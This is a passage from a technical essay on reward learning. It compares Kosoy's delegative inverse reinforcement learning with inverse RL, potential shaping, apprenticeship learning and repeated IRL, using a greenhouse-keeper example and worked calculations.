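In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar pattern for other kinds of irrationality. They modelled biases by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting optimally. When the observer modelled the bias correctly, an irrational person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. But an observer that mistook a systematic bias for random noise could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Even random mistakes can help the observer,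 as with the Boltzmann keeper, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

Researchers were still working on both problems in 2026, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

### A habit that looks like a preference

DIRL is most vulnerable to a systematic bias that makes the wrong action the most likely one. Suppose the keeper wants sun on the plants but used to grow ferns, which need shade, and out of habit still closes the blinds 60% of the time. The agent considers only two hypotheses, and the keeper is β-rational under both. Under the first, the keeper wants sun and opens the blinds 60% of the time. Under the second, the keeper wants shade and closes them 60% of the time.

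With t = 1,000,000, Lemma A's agent delegates about 48 times on average. With 98% probability, it then decides that the keeper wants shade and closes the blinds in every later round, earning almost nothing. The keeper alone would have earned 40% of the maximum, as would an agent that copied the keeper. The DIRL agent does worse because it treats the keeper's less frequent action as the mistake and eliminates it.

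Kosoy's November 2017 revision, which lets a mentor make some systematic errors, doesn't cover this keeper. Closing the blinds is the keeper's favourite action, so it has an implied loss of 0, but it wastes a whole round. If the agent closes the blinds in every round, it loses all the attainable value over the run.

Adding the true explanation to the list doesn't solve the problem either. "Wants sun but closes the blinds out of habit" and "wants shade" give the same probabilities for the keeper's actions, so the agent can't tell them apart. It would delegate in nearly every round and earn about 40%.

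A designer who knew more about the habit could do better. If the keeper used to shade the ferns only at noon, every hypothesis could describe a keeper who is unreliable at noon and β-rational at other times. The agent could then learn in the morning that the keeper wants sun, and open the blinds itself at noon. This arrangement would need its own proof, because the keeper still violates the condition of Kosoy's theorem at noon.

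## Whether the mentor's actions identify the reward, and how the guarantee differs from that of inverse reinforcement learning

Even an agent with an exactly correct model of the keeper's rationality may be unable to tell what the keeper wants. Suppose watering the soil in a greenhouse leaves it moist for the next round, and idling leaves it dry. A keeper who nearly always waters may want moist soil or may just enjoy watering. An observer can't tell which by watching the keeper in this greenhouse, but a DIRL agent can act well without knowing.

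### Two rewards, one keeper

Let γ = exp(-1/t) be the weight of the next round relative to the current one. Here γ is 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon t of about 9.5 rounds. The moist-soil reward is 1 for every round that begins with moist soil, and the watering reward is 0.9 for every round in which the keeper waters.

| Soil now | Action | Moist-soil reward | Watering reward | Q for moist soil | Q for watering | Loss under either reward |
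|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moist | Water | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Moist | Idle | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Dry | Water | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dry | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The two rewards differ in three of the four rows, but the losses are the same in all four. A Boltzmann keeper's choices depend only on the losses, so this keeper behaves identically under both rewards.

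The pair is an example of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. Then change the reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) - Φ(current state).

In the greenhouse, Φ is 1 for moist soil and 0 for dry soil. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it in the following round. After discounting, the gain and loss cancel, so only the starting state's potential affects the total. That potential is the same whatever the agent does next, so no action becomes better or worse relative to the others.

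Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment.

They were interested in designers who add rewards to speed up training, and traced some well-known failures to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. For example, suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1.2 to the moist-soil reward whenever the agent moistens dry soil. The agent will then let the soil dry out every other round to collect the bonus again. Extra rewards derived from a potential would have included a penalty for letting the soil dry.

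Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. They studied demonstrators who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to softmax choices. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k - 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy does not constrain these values, because for every policy that gives each action some probability, and every choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both.

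A softmax demonstrator's behaviour shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good it is to be in that state. The greenhouse has two states, so the behaviour leaves two numbers undetermined, one for each state. One only adds a constant to the reward, which never affects behaviour. The other distinguishes a keeper who wants moist soil from one who enjoys watering.

The reward is further ambiguous if it may also depend on the next state. Shaping the moist-soil reward actually gives 0.9 for each round that ends with moist soil. In this greenhouse, that is the same as 0.9 for each watering, because watering always works. The two rewards would differ only in a round where the keeper watered and the soil stayed dry.

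*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls a change like this S′-redistribution. The rewards for possible next states can change in any way that keeps each action's expected reward the same, and the rewards for impossible next states can change freely. The paper proves that for a Boltzmann demonstrator with a known β, potential shaping and S′-redistribution together account for all the ambiguity in the reward.

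A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward, because it makes no mistakes whose frequency would show how much watering matters. If the soil starts moist, a keeper who always waters also never shows what to do when it is dry. The reward for dry soil could then be almost anything, as long as it gives the keeper no reason to let the soil dry out.

### Changing the horizon or the greenhouse

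More observations of the same keeper can help only if the conditions change. For example, a keeper might be exp(-2x) times as likely to choose an action that loses x rounds of reward as to choose the best one. At γ = 0.9, idling loses 0.9 rounds of reward under both wishes, so the keeper waters 86% of the time under either.

Now suppose the keeper plans with γ = 0.5. A keeper who enjoys watering still loses 0.9 by idling, because the enjoyment is immediate. A keeper who wants moist soil loses only 0.5, because the benefit comes a round later and now counts for half as much. The first waters 86% of the time and the second 73%, a difference of twice the standard error after roughly 40 choices.

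Cao and colleagues proved more generally that a learner can work out the reward up to a constant if it knows the policies of two demonstrators who share that reward but have different discount factors or environments, provided that the two problems are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of potentials. The learner can't identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn it into the same new reward.

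Two environments can look different and still fail this test. Suppose that in one greenhouse the pump works 80% of the time and unwatered soil always dries out. In another, the pump always works, but rain keeps the soil moist in 20% of the rounds when the keeper idles. Watering raises the chance of moist soil by 80 percentage points in both, so with γ = 0.9, a keeper who wants moist soil loses 0.72 rounds of reward by idling in either greenhouse. A keeper who gets 0.72 from each watering loses the same amount, so even unlimited data from both greenhouses can't distinguish the two rewards. A third greenhouse, where the pump works half the time and there is no rain, would distinguish them, because idling there loses 0.45 if the reward is for moist soil and 0.72 if it is for watering.

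Conditions that differ only slightly are enough in theory but of little use in practice. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the original two keepers would water 85.6% and 85.8% of the time, and it would take about 80,000 choices for the difference to reach twice the standard error. Cao and colleagues point out that the method requires solving a system of linear equations. When the conditions are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward.

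*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same setting, in which experts share a reward but have different dynamics and discount rates.

A known end date can also reveal the reward. Suppose the greenhouse closes after a fixed number of rounds, and the state of the soil doesn't matter then. In the last round, a keeper who wants moist soil has no reason to water and does so half the time, while a keeper who enjoys watering still does it 86% of the time. Cao and colleagues showed the general conditions under which this works: the reward must not change over time, the learner must know what the final state is worth, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied amounts of time in each state.

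Another option is to ask the keeper to compare short episodes. In one, the soil starts moist, the keeper idles and the soil dries. In the other, the soil starts dry and the keeper waters. A keeper who wants moist soil prefers the first episode, by 1 to 0, and a keeper who enjoys watering prefers the second, by 0.9 to 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that noisy comparisons between all possible episodes of every length determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. The noise has to follow a Boltzmann formula, so that the frequency of mistakes shows how much the two episodes differ in reward.

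DIRL uses none of these methods. Its mentor acts in one environment with one horizon, and the agent sees only the chosen actions.

### Why the agent can leave the question open

DIRL starts with even less information about the reward than an IRL method that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator. Kosoy's condition only limits how often the mentor takes actions that lose value. No action loses value under a constant reward, so every mentor is β-rational for it. As in early IRL, a constant reward is therefore compatible with anything the mentor does.

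The agent can still act well. Kosoy's 2017 post doesn't spell out the following argument, but it is a direct consequence of the definition of strict β-rationality. Take two hypotheses with the same environment and the same mentor policy but different rewards:

1. Let b be the mentor's most likely action at some history. Since the hypotheses share a mentor policy, b is the same under both.
2. A strictly β-rational mentor's most likely action is always optimal, so b is optimal under both rewards. The same reasoning applies at every other history.
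3. An agent that always takes the mentor's most likely action therefore has no shortfall under either hypothesis.

No evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses, but the same policy is optimal under both, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing which is true. In the greenhouse example, the agent can water forever without learning whether the keeper wants moist soil or enjoys watering.

The argument depends on the mentor's rationality. It fails for the earlier keeper, who opened the blinds half the time whether the plants needed sun or shade. No single action was optimal under both hypotheses, so a β-rational mentor couldn't have had the same policy under both.

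By the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if and only if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. So a learner can't safely optimise an arbitrary reward that fits a β-rational mentor's actions, because it might pick the constant reward, under which weedkiller is as good as water.

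The DIRL agent avoids this mistake because it averages losses over all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. Suppose it is 90% sure that the keeper is indifferent and 10% sure that the keeper wants living plants. Using weedkiller has a loss of 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so its expected loss is 0.1. If the keeper mostly waters under both hypotheses, watering has an expected loss of 0, so the agent waters. The first hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, despite its 90% probability, because both actions have a loss of 0 under it.

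The agent can sometimes find the right action for a single decision even when its remaining hypotheses describe different environments. If the mentor's most likely action at the present history is the same under all of them, that action is optimal under each. This is how the agent with two unmarked taps could learn which one to open before it knew what the tap carried or what the keeper wanted.

A mentor's policies can be nearly the same even when the preferences behind them are opposite. For example, a keeper might open the blinds 50.8% of the time if they prefer them open and 49.2% if they prefer them closed. The agent has to keep delegating until it can tell the two cases apart.

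This helps explain why Kosoy could remove the reward from the algorithm in her November 2017 revision. The agent needs to learn what the mentor would most likely do, and the reward matters only because it makes this predictable. If each hypothesis describes a keeper who pursues one goal all day, the keeper's morning choices are evidence about what they would do in the evening. If the hypotheses instead covered every combination of morning and evening behaviour, with equal probabilities, the agent would have to learn the evening choices separately.

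### Moving to another greenhouse

A reward that is good enough for one environment may fail in another. Suppose an agent has learned to water, but still thinks it equally likely that its keeper wants moist soil or enjoys watering. Its designer moves it to a greenhouse with no keeper to ask. Watering from the greenhouse's leaky tap leaves the soil moist only half the time, while a sprinkler always works. The agent can use only one of them in each round.

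| Choice in every round | Reward per round if the keeper wants moist soil | Reward per round if the keeper enjoys watering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sprinkler | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent uses the tap because its average is higher. If the keeper wanted moist soil, the agent gets only half of what it could have, although it made no mistakes in the first greenhouse.

This problem wouldn't arise if the agent could still delegate to a mentor. A keeper who wanted moist soil would favour the sprinkler, and one who enjoyed watering would favour the tap, so delegating would reveal the difference. For the same reason, Kosoy's theorem covers a move that happens during the run. The hypotheses then predict different mentor actions after the move, so they no longer share a mentor policy. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps its beliefs but moves to a new environment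 without the mentor.

This failure comes from S′-redistribution, which replaced the reward for moist soil with a reward for the keeper watering. Potential shaping alone would not have caused it, since shaping with the right discount factor preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A reward of 0.9 for each round that ends with moist soil, for example, would also have favored the sprinkler.

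This ambiguity can be extreme. In the first greenhouse, the soil always became moist when the keeper watered, so a learner could assign any reward, whether -100 or +100, to watering that fails to moisten the soil. With the leaky tap, half of all waterings fail this way, so that arbitrary reward determines whether using the tap looks terrible or wonderful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that such cases are possible whenever the dynamics change. For any action whose effects differ between the two environments, and any value one chooses, some reward fits the original data perfectly and gives that action the chosen expected reward in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but potential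 shaping can still cause a similar one. The reward for watering in the table is an example, since it also depends only on the current state and action.

A learner can still compromise by planning with the centre of a bounded part of the set of compatible rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli proposed in their 2025 work on reward centroids. In the example above, averaging the two rewards leads the learner to the tap. This is reasonable without further information, but it can't guarantee a good result under the true reward.

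### Matching the expert

Other methods also succeed without identifying the reward. The learner in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tries to match the expert's feature counts, the discounted totals of things such as moist soil and water used. It already knows the dynamics and works as follows:

1. Find the feature weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
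2. Compute an optimal policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
3. Repeat until the widest margin is at most ε.
4. Mix the policies in the collection so that their average feature counts are within ε of the expert's.

The mixture's value then differs from the expert's by at most ε for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, as long as the weights stay within a fixed size limit. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

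Since the learner doesn't know the expert's feature counts exactly, it has to estimate them from demonstrations. With k features, the following number is enough for a success probability of at least 1 - δ:

2k / (ε(1 - γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

For three features, an error of 1% of the maximum value and a 95% chance of success, the learner needs at most about 287,000 demonstrations. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states.

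The guarantee also means that the mixture can't beat the expert by more than ε. In the earlier example with a million-round horizon, the keeper who idled 49% of the time earned about 0.51. A learner that matched that keeper's feature counts would earn about the same, while the DIRL agent earned 0.98. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could examine the collected policies and choose one by hand. The chosen policy could be better than the expert's, but the choice would depend on the designer's own judgement of the goal.

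### Estimating every compatible reward

Some researchers have instead asked how much data a learner needs to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues analysed how errors in estimating the expert's policy and the environment affect the recovered reward, and then a policy trained with that reward in another environment.

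In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved a lower limit for tasks with H rounds, S states and A actions. To estimate the set to accuracy ε with probability 1 - δ, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

H³SA × (S + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

They also showed that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. The learner has a generative model, which means it can sample what would happen next from any state and action, as often as it likes. In the greenhouse, it could test weedkiller a thousand times without harming a plant. A DIRL agent has to find out what weedkiller does, or learn to avoid it, while looking after the only plants it has.

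*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to a learner that observes one optimal expert and several less skilled ones. It shows that the additional experts can make the set of compatible rewards much smaller. For instance, if the learner knows that an assistant who always idles does almost as well as the expert, it can conclude that watering doesn't matter much. It couldn't conclude this just from observing an expert who always waters.

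A DIRL agent can draw similar conclusions from its only mentor. If a β-rational mentor often takes an action, that action can't lose much value. But the mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the agent has no optimal expert to compare them with to learn which of their habits are mistakes.

### Surprising the human as rarely as possible

The guarantee most similar to DIRL's is in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017). In that paper, an agent works for the same human on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as a reward for parking a car. The human also has a hidden reward that is the same in every task, such as a reward for courtesy to other drivers. The agent should maximise the sum of the two.

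In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates the optimal behaviour. Otherwise the human does nothing. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

The algorithm represents the hidden reward as a point in d-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature or state. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and always proposes the best policy for the reward at the centre. If the proposal surprises the human, the human's demonstration is better than the proposal by more than ε under the true reward. The demonstration is no better than the proposal under the central reward, so the true reward must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side, then finds the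 smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

Each surprise reduces the volume of the ellipsoid by at least a fixed percentage. The volume can't shrink to zero, because the cuts never remove rewards very close to the true one. Together, these facts limit the number of surprises to

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

With ten dimensions and ε = 0.01, each surprise removes at least 4.4% of the volume, and there can be at most about 1,570 surprises, however many tasks there are. Amin and colleagues also proved that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d × ln(1/ε) mistakes. Some dependence on d is therefore unavoidable, but a gap remains between the d in this lower bound and the d² in the upper bound.

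Lemma A in Kosoy's post uses the same kind of argument, with uncertainty in place of volume. But a mentor who makes mistakes may reveal very little with each choice, whereas an optimal demonstration always rules out half the ellipsoid. The limit on delegations therefore grows with the horizon, while the limit on surprises doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

Neither agent has to identify the reward. If an adversary gives the Repeated IRL agent the same task every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the human again, without learning anything more about the hidden reward. But if no possible task could lead to another surprise, the agent's estimate must be within ε of the true reward in every dimension. The known task rewards fix the scale, so only a constant remains undetermined.

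An agent that can choose its own tasks identifies the reward much faster. Amin and colleagues describe an environment where the human can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. In each task, the agent adds a known reward or penalty for staying and observes whether the human stays. If the human stays despite a penalty of 0.5, staying must be worth at least 0.5 to them. Each task halves the range of possible values in every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to determine rewards between -1 and 1 to within 0.01.

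This doesn't work in every environment. If all policies lead to the same states equally often, the human has no reason to prefer one, and no additional reward will make their choices informative. A DIRL agent would also struggle to run such experiments because it has only one environment and one run, so it would have to change the real greenhouse to see how the keeper responds.

In Repeated IRL, the human must check every proposal and notice any serious error. A DIRL mentor can ignore the agent until it asks for help, but the agent has to recognise when it is unsure. When the Repeated IRL agent demonstrates its behaviour by acting instead of submitting a policy, the human steps in only after a bad action. Amin and colleagues then have the human continue from the state where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. Delegation also gives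 the agent advice for its current state, but before it acts, which matters if the bad action would have been fatal.

The table below compares the guarantees.

| Method | What the learner sees | Main assumptions | What the theorem limits | Irreversible mistakes | Can the learner beat the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Demonstrations collected in advance | Known dynamics; reward is a weighted sum of known features | Difference from the expert's value | The learner can plan around them | By at most ε |
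| Estimating compatible rewards | The expert's choices and samples of any action | Optimal expert; finitely many states | Error in the estimated set of rewards | Harmless, because the learner only takes samples | No, the expert is optimal |
| Repeated IRL | Optimal behaviour after each surprise | Known dynamics; the human checks every proposal | Number of surprises | Confined to one task | No, the human is optimal |
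| DIRL | The mentor's action after each delegation | The truth is on the list; β grows faster than t^(2/3) | Shortfall from the best attainable value | Permanent, and possible throughout the run | Yes |

DIRL uses a stronger benchmark, but its limit on the shortfall isn't useful at ordinary horizons. For six hypotheses and a horizon of a million rounds, Lemma A gives no limit, whereas the ellipsoid algorithm's limit of 1,570 surprises applies from the first task. Much of the difference arises because the Repeated IRL agent knows the dynamics and learns from a human who never errs, while the DIRL agent has to learn an unknown world from a mentor who may take the best action only slightly more often than a useless one.
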